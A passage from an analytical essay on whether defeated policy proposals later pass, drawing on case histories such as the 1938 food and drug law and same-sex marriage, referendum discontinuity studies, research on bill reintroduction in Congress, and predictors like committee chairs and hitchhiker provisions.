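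Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938. Both Junod and the FDA, in its official history, credit the horror of the deaths with pushing it through Congress. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a 2007 article on the act, says scholars commonly say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals.

But Cavers's account suggests the deaths had a narrower effect. He thought some new law had been likely all along, and that the fight was over how strong it would be. The deaths led directly to one important addition, a rule that companies must establish a new drug's safety before selling it. Separately, Congress removed an obstacle to the bill in March 1938, when it settled the dispute over advertising in the Federal Trade Commission's favour in another act. Tugwell had also left the government in 1937.

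Opposition to the bill continued even after the deaths. Apple growers, who feared limits on pesticide residues, persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any federal district court block the new regulations. The secretary of agriculture said keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with that clause, and House and Senate negotiators softened it only in the last days. The press still paid the bill little attention. By Cavers's count, the New York Times put it on the front page once in five years, for a disturbance in the Senate galleries in 1935.

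The disaster clearly strengthened the drug provisions, and it may have brought the final vote forward. But Copeland had a bill ready when the deaths happened because he had already spent four years on it, so the case is weaker evidence that a campaign can wait for a disaster and then win easily.

### Three faster wins

Supporters of the UK Climate Change Act mainly had to win over the government, rather than several separate centres of power. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons largely controls what comes to a vote, so a bill was likely to pass once the government agreed to it. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, drafted a bill that backbench MPs presented in April 2005, and more than 400 MPs later signed a motion backing the idea. The government promised its own bill in November 2006. The opposition parties also supported that bill, and only a handful of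 MPs voted against it.

Campaigners for a ban on landmines changed where governments negotiated. Six organisations launched the international campaign in 1992. At a UN conference that worked by consensus, a few reluctant countries could prevent a ban, and the talks ended without one in May 1996. That October Canada invited willing countries to sign a ban in Ottawa by the end of the following year. In December 1997, 122 of them signed. This route was faster, but the treaty went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, which are among the largest military powers.

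The Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the first bill without objection in December 2024, but the House let it lapse. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House passed it in April by 409 to 2. The proposal was narrow, the harm was easy to explain, and few legislators wanted to defend the images. Campaigns to impose costly new duties on an industry are unlikely to win as easily.

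### Same-sex marriage: states first, then the Supreme Court

The campaign for same-sex marriage did not depend on any one bill. *Betting on the Tortoise* (Foster, Solomon and colleagues, 2024), a report by the Bridgespan Group, which advises charities and donors, gives the most detailed count of the campaign's gains and losses. It counts 88 smaller policy victories and at least 23 major setbacks over 22 years.

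Their account begins in Hawaii, where in 1993 the state's supreme court refused to dismiss a lawsuit by same-sex couples who wanted to marry. Opponents responded with an amendment to the state constitution and, in 1996, a federal law against recognising such marriages. Advocates then looked for states with sympathetic courts. A ruling in Vermont led to civil unions in 2000, and in 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled for full marriage rights. Campaigners lost narrowly in the courts of New York, Maryland and New Jersey. California's supreme court ruled in their favour in 2008, and voters overturned the decision a few months later.

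That defeat led the campaign to change its message. It had talked mostly about the legal benefits of marriage, such as hospital visits and equal tax treatment. Opinion research suggested that most people, gay or straight, associated marriage with love and commitment, so advocates began to talk about that instead. Foster and colleagues report that public support and state victories then rose strongly. One of the four authors, Marc Solomon, was national campaign director of Freedom to Marry, the organisation that led the change, so the account is partly a participant's view. Support could also have risen for other reasons.

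Voters were slower to approve same-sex marriage than some courts and legislatures. Supporters lost 30 statewide ballot measures in a row before their first wins in 2012. In June 2013, two Supreme Court rulings required the federal government to recognise same-sex marriages from states that allowed them and cleared the way for marriages to resume in California. Thirty-five states still banned same-sex marriage, and two more neither allowed nor banned it, according to the Jackson Free Press. That left 13 states where same-sex couples could marry or soon could.

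By 2015, 37 states allowed same-sex marriage. Much of the increase over the previous two years came from federal judges, who relied on the 2013 ruling on federal recognition to strike down state bans. The last major defeat came in November 2014, when a federal appeals court upheld the bans in four states. That defeat helped bring about the win, because it conflicted with other appeals courts' decisions and led the Supreme Court to take up the case. Within eight months, on 26 June 2015, the Court ruled for same-sex marriage nationwide (Time 2015).

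Public approval rose from 27% to more than 60% over the whole campaign, according to Bridgespan (2017). The Yale law professor Eskridge calls the outcome a "swift victory", and it was swift by the standard of social change. But the campaign took twenty years to reach 13 states and only two more to reach 37, so a funder who extrapolated from the first two decades would have expected a much later win.

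### Bridgespan's case for small steps

Foster and colleagues use marriage as one of ten examples of incremental change. They describe the ten as major national advances of the past century, from progressive to conservative, but do not explain why they chose these rather than others. For each, they measured the time from the creation of an organisation or movement that helped lead the effort to a large federal victory:

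| Movement | Start | Victory | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentencing reform | 2007 | First Step Act, 2018 | 11 |
| Same-sex marriage | 2003 | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 | 12 |
| Disability rights | 1974 | Americans with Disabilities Act, 1990 | 16 |
| Legal abortion | 1955 | Roe v. Wade, 1973 | 18 |
| Social Security | 1930 | Amendments of 1950 | 20 |
| Environmental protection | 1951 | Clean Water Act, 1972 | 21 |
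| Women's suffrage | 1890 | Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | 30 |
| Gun rights | 1977 | Heller ruling, 2008 | 31 |
| Abortion restriction | 1974 | Dobbs ruling, 2022 | 48 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1970 | Presidential support for decriminalisation, 2022 | 52 |

The average is about 26 years, and the median is between 20 and 21. Foster and colleagues report a close average of 25 years, with an average of at least 40 smaller wins for each large one.

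Several of these lengths depend heavily on which dates the researchers chose. The marriage campaign lasts 12 years here, counted from the founding of Freedom to Marry, rather than the 22 years given in the report's opening. The Social Security campaign would last five years instead of 20 if it ended with the original Social Security Act, which Congress passed in 1935. For marijuana, a president's support for decriminalisation is a step towards a federal law, which campaigners had still not won in 2022.

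Foster and colleagues conclude from these cases that national change usually builds up from local and partial wins. The successful movements picked places where they could win and changed how the public saw the issue, and seven of the ten found unexpected allies. In most of the movements, a specialised organisation coordinated the strategy. The report recommends that funders give such organisations flexible, long-term support.

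This is reasonable advice, but ten successes can't show that small steps raise the chance of a large win. That would require comparing them with campaigns that won small victories and then stalled, and with campaigns that sought a national law from the start. Small wins can also give opponents an argument. By 2008 more than 40 states restricted insurers' use of genetic information, and a 1996 federal law had already achieved some of what Slaughter's first bill proposed. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the existing state and federal laws made another one unnecessary.

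### What a table of wins can and cannot show

The seven acts of Congress took a total of 31 Congresses to pass, or one win for every 4.4 Congresses (23% per cycle). This overstates the true win rate because the table includes only campaigns that won. Adding one unfinished campaign, Roybal-Allard's domestic violence proposal, with its fifteen completed Congresses, lowers the rate to 15%.

The table also leaves out many quick wins. None of the seven laws passed in its first Congress, whereas most of the changes in the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues came in the first two years. People remember and write histories of laws that took a long fight, but few people notice a minor provision that passes at the first attempt. A list of well-known reforms can therefore make winning look more certain and slower than it is.

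Campaigns have taken anywhere from eleven months to 22 years to win, and one that has failed in six Congresses can still win in the seventh. The histories also help a funder see what was blocking a bill. The president blocked family leave, and a few committee chairs blocked genetic non-discrimination, so more cosponsors could not solve either problem. In both cases, the sponsors had made their main concessions before the last failure, and officeholders changed just before the win.

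A favourable change of officeholders does not guarantee that a bill will pass, though. Clinton signed family leave and the Brady law in 1993, but the same Congress let his health care reform lapse the following year. The genetic bill and the domestic violence proposal both began in the 104th Congress, seven months apart, and neither had become law by the end of 2006. The genetic bill passed in the Congress that began in 2007, while sponsors of the domestic violence proposal were still reintroducing it in 2026.

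## What happens after a first defeat

Researchers have to start from defeats and follow them forward to find out how often campaigns recover. Their results seem to conflict. Many US towns that narrowly voted down funding for open land approved some within five years. However, most policies that narrowly lost a statewide referendum were not in force a century later. In the House of Representatives, reintroduced bills became law less often than new ones.

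### Towns that narrowly lost a vote

Many US towns must get voters' approval before borrowing money or raising taxes. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studies 1,640 referendums on preserving open land that 1,031 municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. About a third of the municipalities (351) held more than one.

To measure the effect of losing, Gill and colleagues compared towns that narrowly rejected a land purchase with towns that narrowly approved one, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. A town that rejects a purchase by 30 points probably cares less about open land than one that approves it by 30, and would probably hold fewer later votes on the subject even if losing had no effect. But if a measure needs 50%, a town where 49.5% vote yes probably differs very little from one where 50.5% do, and bad weather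 or a popular candidate elsewhere on the ballot could have swapped their results. So if narrow losers later behave differently from narrow winners, the result itself is the likely reason.

The researchers fitted a curve to the number of later referendums on each side of the passing threshold and measured the gap between the two curves at the threshold. Some measures needed 60% or two-thirds of the vote, so they used each measure's distance from its own threshold. Towns within five points of the threshold on either side had similar social and economic characteristics, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated results to get them just over it. An ordinary comparison of losers and winners gave an answer that differed from this one by an order of magnitude.

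Over the next five years, towns where a referendum narrowly failed held an average of 0.47 more referendums than towns where one narrowly passed, and they passed 0.28 more. The gap in referendums held was already about 0.3 after one year, so campaigners often tried again quickly. Second attempts won about half the time, which is a good rate for a proposal that has just lost but below the roughly 75% that Gill and colleagues give for referendums in general.

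The researchers take the results to mean that nearly half of the towns try again after a failure and that over a quarter pass a later measure. The figures don't quite establish this, because they are differences between towns that narrowly lost and towns that narrowly won. Part of the gap could come from narrow winners holding fewer votes once they have their money, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, if narrow winners held 0.2 further referendums each, then narrow losers held 0.67. The researchers also used every referendum as a starting point, so some of the "first" defeats were a town's second or third.

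The data also can't show whether the second vote concerned the same land, so a town that voted against buying one farm and later bought another counts as having recovered. That may be enough for a funder who wants more conservation, but not for one who wanted to save the first farm.

Support usually rose at the second vote. In towns where the proposal had lost by less than ten points, the yes vote was 10.7 points higher the next time. Some of this increase would probably have happened without any persuasion, because an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more typical one, and the typical result in these towns was about ten points above the threshold. Voters may also like a proposal more the second time they see it, and Gill and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Voters in these towns mostly liked paying for open land, so a less popular policy might not gain as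 much after a defeat.

Revising the proposal seems to explain little of the recovery. In their next proposal, towns that had lost asked for about 40% less money per person than towns that had won, but this difference weakened when the researchers looked only at close results. Among narrow losers, asking for less was not associated with a larger yes vote. Most towns also kept the same type of financing. Of those that had lost, five switched to a bond and five to a tax. All ten won their next vote, by margins of 4 to 26 points, but ten cases are too few to show that switching helped.

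Two other changes looked more promising. Some proposals split the money between land preservation and other purposes, such as affordable housing. Those that narrowly lost gained support when the revised version gave conservation a larger share. Moving the vote to a presidential election day was also associated with a higher yes vote, perhaps because more people turned out, but the association disappeared when Gill and colleagues included midterm elections. These comparisons cover only towns that chose to try again and chose what to change, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of proposals just above and just below the passing line.

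Even with second attempts, the towns that lost never caught up, on average, with the winners in conservation funding, because most did not pass a later measure and those that tried again tended to ask for less.

### A century after a close state vote

Zach Freitas-Groff used the same method to study much longer periods. The study was his job market paper at Stanford, according to *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), posted under the username zdgroff, summarizes the results for effective altruists and answers readers' questions.

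The paper tracks more than 800 policies put to state referendums since 1900 in which the vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Many of the policies that lost became law in the following years or decades, and then the share in force leveled off. A century after the vote, just under 40% of the policies that lost were in force, compared with just under 80% of those that won.

The share of defeated campaigns that eventually won may be higher than 40%, because some policies could have passed and then been repealed. Still, the figure shows that a narrow defeat often has lasting effects. Nearly even votes left some states with a policy for generations and others without it.

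Freitas-Groff thinks the main reason is that an issue's salience, the attention people pay to it, is unusually high around a referendum and then falls. After that, few people try to repeal a policy that passed or propose one again that failed. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built up their own support.

The original result mattered less for policies that affected more people directly or had received more news coverage before the election. A policy's estimated importance and its projected cost to the state made no difference. This suggests that campaigners have a better chance of reversing a defeat, and opponents of reversing a win, if the subject continues to get public attention.

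The 40-point gap between narrow winners and narrow losers includes the effect of later attempts. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) describes the same problem in research on school spending. If a district rejects a spending measure and votes again, its later results reflect both votes. The gap therefore understates the value of a win when nobody plans to try again.

Freitas-Groff adjusted for this with a method that the economists Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein had developed for school bonds. The method makes the fairly strong assumption that a win has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one. The adjusted effect was about 60 percentage points. On these estimates, later attempts made up for about a third of the loss from a narrow defeat.

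This fits reasonably well with the land referendums. If each narrow loss leads to 0.28 additional wins later, as Gill and colleagues found, then a 60-point effect should shrink to

60 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 43 points,

which is close to the gap between the state policies. The match is only a rough check, because one estimate covers towns over five years and the other covers states over a century.

### Weaker versions in Congress

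Freitas-Groff also looked at legislation and at referendums outside the United States and found a similar pattern, though the samples were much smaller and the follow-up was shorter. A reader, Erich Grunewald, asked whether the pattern would hold for federal regulations. Freitas-Groff expected that it broadly would, but with a somewhat greater chance of a weaker version being adopted later. In the case studies of Congress, failed policies often passed later in a weaker form, and the results for taxes were similar.

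The difference probably comes from how much room each process leaves for negotiation. Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject the text, whereas legislators can change a bill until enough of them support it. According to Freitas-Groff, the long-term effect of losing in Congress might disappear if a weaker version counts as the same policy. A funder's view of a defeat therefore depends, as with chemical safety reform, on how much of the policy a compromise would have to keep.

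### How long a win is worth paying for

Effective altruist organisations often assume that a successful campaign brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff argued that this is much too low, and that a policy which passes is in place for at least 100 additional years on average. If so, a campaign with a low chance of winning could still be a good investment, and so could a second attempt after a defeat.

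Vasco Grilo, another reader, thought this overstated the case. He said that analysts who assume five years usually also assume a constant annual benefit, and may choose a short period to account for benefits that fade or that another policy would have provided. Freitas-Groff agreed that the two assumptions depend on each other and was willing to use 50 to 100 years instead of 150, but still thought five to ten years was far too short. Grilo then asked why halving the figure would be enough, and suggested measuring what policies are meant to change, such as the number of hens in cages.

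Grilo has a point, because a law can stay on the books long after it has stopped doing anything, and Freitas-Groff's data only record whether the policy, or a version of it, is in place. Freitas-Groff did check whether arguably obsolete policies explained the result, and dropping them made the effect larger. But the check removes only the clearest cases and doesn't measure the benefits of the remaining policies.

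Freitas-Groff also warned that a policy might stop mattering within 50 years for technological reasons, and gave transformative AI as an example. For a funder of campaigns for AI safety laws, the average persistence of policies since 1900 is therefore a poor guide to the value of a win. It matters more whether a defeated proposal can pass in the next few years.

John Halstead, who welcomed the findings as an argument for policy work, pointed out in the same discussion that persistence also makes bad laws more harmful. A campaign that accepts a badly designed compromise to avoid another defeat may have to live with it for decades.

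### Bills that return to the House

González-Aller studied 105,636 House bills introduced from 1979 to 2015 and found that reintroduced bills did worse at every stage. The statistical model uses a running count of how many times the same member has introduced a bill with the same title, so in the dissertation's example, the six introductions of the SAFE Act are numbered 1 to 6. The results therefore apply to each further introduction, rather than to reintroduced bills as a group.

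Each further introduction goes with about 21% lower odds of becoming law, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. This figure comes from the model's logistic coefficient of −0.24, which means that each further introduction multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>−0.24</sup>, or about 0.79 (*e* is about 2.718).

| Outcome | Coefficient | Change in odds per further introduction |
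| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee reports the bill | −0.12 | −11% |
| House passes the bill | −0.17 | −16% |
| Bill becomes law | −0.24 | −21% |
| Bill becomes law, among those the House passed | −0.16 | −15% |

A 21% fall in the odds is small in absolute terms when the chance of passing is already low. If a bill had a 5% chance on its first introduction, its chance under the model would be about 4% on the second, 3.2% on the third and 1.6% on the sixth. Over six introductions, it would have about a 17% chance of passing at least once. This calculation assumes that the odds fall by the same proportion each time, but González-Aller suggests that some bills may need a certain number of introductions before they advance.

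None of this shows that reintroducing a bill harms it. The model adjusts for the sponsor's party, seniority and committee seats, the number of cosponsors, and some measures of the bill's importance. But it can't fully adjust for how hard a policy is to pass, and the hardest bills to pass are the ones that are reintroduced repeatedly.

Reintroducing a bill also takes little work. For the 2013 version of the SAFE Act, González-Aller turned the previous text into a Word document and sent it to the House's drafting office, which suggested new section titles and changed little else. If a bill is meant mainly to state a position, introducing it a fifth time works about as well as introducing it the first time. Another example is the Health Equity and Accountability Act, a bill on health disparities that members introduced eight times in 15 years. It consistently died in committee, but the people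 González-Aller interviewed had reasons for supporting it beyond passing a law.

Every introduction of a bill counts the same in the data, but congressional offices distinguish serious attempts from ritual ones. A legislative aide told González-Aller that when the office hopes a bill will advance, it sends the member to the House floor with a cosponsorship sheet and asks advocacy groups to promote the bill. When it reintroduces a bill that it doesn't expect to advance, it just emails the previous cosponsors' offices.

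*Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) found that members were more likely to reintroduce a failed bill if it had many cosponsors, especially if it had early support or support from the committee handling it. Public and media attention also made a return more likely. The paper used similarities in the text to identify bills that came back between 2003 and 2023. An earlier version, *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), found that backing from the sponsor's own party was particularly important.

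So reintroduced bills are probably stronger, on average, than the failed bills that members abandon. They still do worse than new bills, which suggests that many face serious obstacles. But the studies identify reintroductions differently and cover different years, and popularity with cosponsors can also make a bill worth reintroducing for show.

Matching bills by title and sponsor also misses some repeated failures, as with the SAFE Act and its predecessors, and can miss late wins. For example, the 2008 bill that made health insurers cover mental health care reached the president under the title of the financial rescue package. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell whether González-Aller's result is too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough.

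Another error makes campaigns look less successful than they were, because the data count a bill as a failure even when the other chamber's version becomes law. For example, a proposal to expand disease screening for newborns failed in three Congresses without any committee action. In the next Congress, a House committee approved Representative Roybal-Allard's bill, but the president signed the Senate version. The data recorded the House bill as another failure, even though the campaign had won on its fourth attempt.

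### Near misses and dead proposals

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. The referendum studies compare proposals that narrowly lost with ones that narrowly won, whereas González-Aller compares old bills with new ones. A defeated proposal can have a decent chance of passing later and still be less likely to pass than an average new proposal. This was true of the land referendums, where second attempts won about half the time and referendums in general won about three-quarters of the time.

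The defeats also differ in how close they were. Every policy in the state study came within 2.5 points of passing, while most bills in Congress never get out of committee. A proposal that nearly won may need only a small shift in support or turnout, but a bill that never left committee may have almost no support in Congress.

Applying the referendum findings to heavy defeats would be risky. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), a study of school spending votes and house prices, warns that places with decisive results may differ systematically from places with close ones. Gill and colleagues expected campaigners who lost badly to give up or try another route, such as the courts or a legislature, but their comparison of narrow wins and losses could not test this.

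Freitas-Groff gave some evidence on less evenly divided votes in reply to a reader, MichaelStJules. In states where a measure needs more than a simple majority, proposals can lose even though most voters support them. The long-term results in those states were broadly similar. More of the defeated policies may have passed later, especially in the first decade, but the estimates were imprecise. In a simulation, the effect of passing a policy with more than 55% support was about a quarter smaller after a century, because popular policies were more likely to pass eventually anyway. These results give some reason to persist with a popular proposal that a special voting rule has blocked, but they are weak evidence about whether to persist with an unpopular one.

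In a legislature, it can be hard to tell a proposal that nearly passed from one that has no chance. A recorded vote helps, as with the Brady bill's narrow loss the day before the Senate passed it. But most failed bills have no such vote, and some, like the genetic non-discrimination bill, are stuck in committee even though a majority would pass them. The newborn screening bill had shown no visible progress in three Congresses before it became law. A lack of progress is therefore a reason to lower the estimate of a proposal's chances, but it doesn't prove that the proposal will never pass.

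None of these studies compares campaigns that try again with similar ones that give up, which is the comparison a funder would most like to see. Campaigners who return after a loss often do so because they have support, money or a friendly new official, any of which could also explain a later win. The 50% win rate for repeat land referendums is therefore an estimate for campaigns that chose to return, in places where such measures usually pass. For a federal bill that has already gone two Congresses without a win, the 7% to 15% chance of policy change in the next cycle is a safer starting point.

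## Signs that a defeated proposal will pass later

The 7% to 15% chance of policy change in the next cycle is an average, and some defeated proposals are much more likely to pass than others. Political scientists have tested several features that might predict which ones will pass, but most of this research covers all the bills in a legislature and doesn't separate out proposals that returned after a defeat. A feature that helps bills in general probably helps returning ones too, though nobody has measured by how much.

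### Moderate proposals and support from the other party

To become law, a bill needs votes from members near the political centre of each chamber, and in the Senate it usually needs some from the minority party. A moderate bill should therefore do better than one that only the sponsor's party likes. For a long time this was hard to test, because researchers usually judge how moderate a bill is from how members voted on it, and most failed bills never get a vote.

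Interest groups often declare support for or opposition to a bill before any vote, so their positions can help place even bills that died in committee on a left–right scale. *Pivots or Partisans?* (Crosson, Lorenz and Furnas, 2025) combines these positions with votes and cosponsorships to place 1,007 bills from 2007 to 2016. A 2023 version of the paper reports that 34 of the bills became law, 120 passed one chamber and 853 did neither. The new laws were generally closer to the chamber's median member than the bills that failed. They were also farther from the median member of the sponsor's party, so sponsors seem to have given up something their party colleagues wanted.

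Of two Republican bills from 2011 meant to cut spending, only one was judged moderate enough to pass. It would have ended taxpayer funding for presidential campaigns, a small fund already in decline. The other would have made every federal agency cut its workforce by 10% in under ten years.

This doesn't show that watering down a defeated bill will get it through. The comparison rests on 34 laws and doesn't adjust for who sponsored them. Committee chairs and majority-party members introduce more moderate bills, and their bills have a better chance of a hearing anyway. The scale also depends partly on who supported each bill, so "moderate" nearly means "acceptable to both sides". A bill can become weaker without becoming more acceptable, and asking for less money did not help the land referendums that had narrowly failed.

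Cosponsors from the other party are a simpler sign of broad appeal. Dobson (2025), in *The Bipartisan Path Revisited*, analysed 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures between 2009 and 2018 and found that legislators got more done during terms when a larger share of their cosponsors came from the other party. Earlier research had found the same in Congress. Dobson's coefficients imply that the benefit peaked when that share was about 45% and then declined.

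The effect of cosponsorship is modest. An increase from 20% to 40% is associated with about as much extra success as one or two more terms in office, and much less than chairing a committee. Part of this association may exist because members like to sign bills that look likely to pass. Cosponsors also can't help much when someone else is blocking the bill, as supporters of the genetic non-discrimination law found for more than a decade.

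Dobson also found that legislators who cosponsored more of the other party's bills attracted more cosponsors from that party to their own bills. A campaign that needs cosponsors from the other party could therefore look for a sponsor who already cosponsors that party's bills.

### The sponsor's position and record

*Breaking Gridlock* (Volden and Wiseman, 2011) tracked all 119,040 public bills introduced in the House from 1973 to 2002. Of these, 4.1% became law, but only 1.6% of the 9,740 health bills did. Much of the gap arose in committee, where health bills were half as likely as other bills to reach the House floor. Success rates ranged from 1.3% for social welfare to 10.4% for public lands, so a funder who judges a campaign by the average for all bills could misjudge it badly.

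The researchers scored each member on how far their health bills advanced, with an average score of 1. The score combined the member's share of all health bills introduced with their share of those that reached each later stage, and gave more weight to important bills. Other things being equal, majority-party members scored about 1.2 and minority-party members just under 0.8. Chairing a health subcommittee, or its parent committee, added about 11 points.

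Two Democratic subcommittee chairs had especially high scores. Paul Rogers scored above 150 in each of three Congresses in the 1970s, and Henry Waxman later scored above 100 until Republicans won the House in 1994. Both were skilled legislators, but Waxman's influence fell sharply once he lost the chair. The scores also slightly overstate the chairs' advantage, because chairs often sponsor bills on behalf of the whole committee.

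A member's score in one Congress was a good predictor of their score in the next, so the sponsor's record is worth checking. Seniority is a weaker guide, because senior members introduced more health bills but their bills did not do much better than junior members' bills.

A new sponsor can get a stalled proposal passed. In the 1960s, junior senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill to strengthen federal regulation of car safety. It had 12 cosponsors but stalled in committee. The committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, had recently survived a tough re-election campaign and was looking for an issue to champion. Early the next year he introduced his own bill with much of Ribicoff's language, and it became law in 1966, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*.

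Volden and Wiseman found no sign that moderate members did better with health bills, which seems to contradict the later finding about moderate proposals. But they measured the sponsor's ideology and assumed that members propose bills close to their own views. Crosson and colleagues found that members often propose something more moderate than they would like. The sponsor's ideology is also a poor guide because its effect may differ by party. An abstract in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series* reports that the more effective lawmakers were moderates among Republicans but liberals among Democrats. After a defeat, it makes more sense to ask whether the sponsor will be in the majority and on the right committee than whether he or she is a centrist.

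### Passing inside a larger bill

Proposals that fail as separate bills increasingly become law as part of larger ones. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, traced the Senate bills that got past the committee stage, about 550 in each Congress:

| Fate of the bill | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Became law on its own | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law inside another measure | 7% | 10% | 18% |
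| Passed the Senate but did not become law | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

In 2021–22, a funder who looked only for separate laws would have counted 29% of these bills as successes, when the true figure was 47%. Among bills that had already passed the House, the share that became law inside other measures also rose, though on a smaller scale, from 7% to 12%, while 28% became law on their own in each of the three Congresses.

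The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* reports that, of all bills in Congress, more now become law inside other measures than on their own. Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson call such bills "hitchhikers" in *More Effective Than We Thought*. They searched for them with software similar to plagiarism detectors, and in a summary for LegBranch they report that hitchhikers made up about half of all bills that became law over two decades. Their sponsors were more often ordinary members or in the minority party. Perhaps a provision deep inside a long bill attracts less partisan attention, so members can judge it on its merits.

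The 2010 health care law passed with no Republican votes, yet it included nursing home transparency rules that the researchers traced to a Republican-sponsored bill. Committee members from both parties had worked on the rules for years. The bill that became the health care law began as a seven-page proposal on mortgage assistance for service personnel.

State legislatures also pass stalled proposals as part of other bills. In Connecticut, ideas from at least 122 bills that had stalled in committee passed as part of 33 other measures in 2024, according to Inside Investigator's *Over 100 bill concepts incorporated into other legislation*. The legislature's research office tracked only fully drafted bills that had received a public hearing, so its count can't show whether the hearings helped.

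The federal research probably misses many late wins, because the software matched only complete bills from the same Congress. If a bill died in one Congress and part of it passed inside a defence bill in the next, the hitchhiker count would leave it out. Coming close to passing is an encouraging sign. Volden and Wiseman note, without giving a number, that many bills that passed the House and a Senate committee but died on the Senate floor went on to pass in a later Congress.

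After a defeat, a campaign should find out which bills Congress has to pass next, such as the annual defence authorisation, and who controls their text. A promise from the relevant committee chair to include the proposal in one of them is probably worth more than several new cosponsors for a separate bill.

### Policy windows and disasters

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why a proposal can be ignored for years and then pass quickly. Officials have to see a problem as urgent, a workable proposal has to be ready, and the political mood or the people in office have to favour action. These conditions develop separately. When they coincide, a policy window opens, and advocates have a short time to present their proposal as a solution to the problem before attention moves elsewhere. Some windows open on a schedule, such as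 when a law expires or a new president takes office, while others follow a disaster or scandal.

The policy-window account fits many histories of reform, including that of the 1938 food and drug law, but it is hard to use for forecasting. People usually identify a window after a law has passed, which leaves out windows that closed without one. A fair test has to start with the disasters, including those that did not lead to a law.

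Studying a single tragedy can give the wrong idea of whether tragedies lead to laws, as two school shootings show. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for wider background checks on gun buyers, six votes short of the 60 needed. After a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Congress passed a modest gun law within about a month. It tightened checks on buyers under 21 but left out the universal checks that the House had approved in 2019.

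The proposals that pass when a window opens also may not be the ones that have waited longest. Jeremy Gelman traced the ideas in seven landmark laws, all passed when a window was open, back to their first appearance in Congress. According to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress*, ideas that had lingered had usually been around for only a few years, and about 15% of the ideas entered at the very end of the process. The method relied on matching text, so an old idea in new words could look new. Still, a campaign that expects a window should keep its text up to date and stay in touch with the staff who will write the final bill, because having proposed the idea first may count for little.

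### Adoption by the states

Advocates who lose in Congress often turn to the states. If a law works in one state, legislators elsewhere can copy it with less risk. Companies that face different rules in different states may start to prefer a single national law, although they may want a weak one that overrides state laws.

The evidence that state laws lead to federal ones is mixed, according to Volden and Wiseman's review of earlier research. They found that members of Congress who had served in a state legislature, and could bring ideas with them, were no better than others at advancing health bills. But ideas can also reach Congress through lobbyists, governors and the press, which they did not test. One of the studies they cite, by Charles Shipan and Volden, found that city smoking laws led to state ones mainly where the state had a professional legislature and strong health groups. Elsewhere,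 local action could relieve the pressure for a state law.

The effect of state laws also varied in past campaigns. They helped the campaign for same-sex marriage but gave opponents of the genetic non-discrimination bill an argument against it. So when a second or third state adopts a policy, that is a good sign for campaigns in similar states but weak evidence that Congress will adopt it too.

### Public support

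Public opinion makes some difference to whether Congress passes a bill. Between 2006 and 2022, the Cooperative Election Study, a large annual survey, asked Americans about 95 prominent proposals that needed approval from both chambers. Congress passed 35 of the 69 proposals with majority public support (51%) and 8 of the 26 without it (31%). Because only 26 proposals lacked majority support, chance could explain part of the gap. Both rates are also far higher than a typical campaign can expect, because the survey covered issues on which Congress was close to a decision.

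The Senate was the main obstacle, passing only 37 of the 69 popular proposals while the House passed 60. Popular proposals that caused little division between the parties' voters passed nearly two-thirds of the time when one party held both chambers, but about 40% of the time when control was split.

Letting the government negotiate drug prices had the support of 89% of the public, more than almost any other proposal in the survey. The House passed a bill to allow it in 2019, but the Republican-controlled Senate did not take it up. In 2022, after Democrats had won control of the Senate, they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which let Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs. They used a budget procedure that doesn't allow a filibuster. The proposal was already popular in 2019, and it passed in 2022 because control of the Senate had changed and it could be part of a larger bill.

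National opinion on the proposals in the survey rarely changed much from year to year. A proposal that failed with 60% support in polls will probably have about the same support at the next attempt, so another poll showing 60% is not a reason to expect it to pass.

### Scoring a campaign on nine conditions

Funders have tried to combine signs like these into a single estimate. *Assessing Advocacy*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, presents a checklist of nine conditions that Redstone Strategy Group, a consulting firm, developed with the Hewlett Foundation and several advocacy groups. Here are the conditions, with the stage of policymaking to which each belongs and how it compares with the research:

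| Condition | Stage | Support from the research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functioning legislature, court or agency | Agenda | Good: divided control of Congress held back even popular proposals |
| Open policy window | Agenda | Plausible, but hard to recognise in advance |
| Feasible solution | Agenda | Mixed, judging by the spread of state policies |
| Flexible master plan | Adoption | Untested |
| Strong campaign leaders | Adoption | Untested for advocates, though legislators' past success predicts later success |
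| Influential coalition | Adoption | Mixed: cross-party cosponsors help a little, but the number of allies did not reliably predict success |
| Mobilised public | Adoption | Limited: about half of prominent popular proposals failed |
| Powerful inside champions | Adoption | Strong: committee chairs had by far the largest advantage |
| Clear path to implementation | Implementation | Matters for the benefits of a law more than for its passage |

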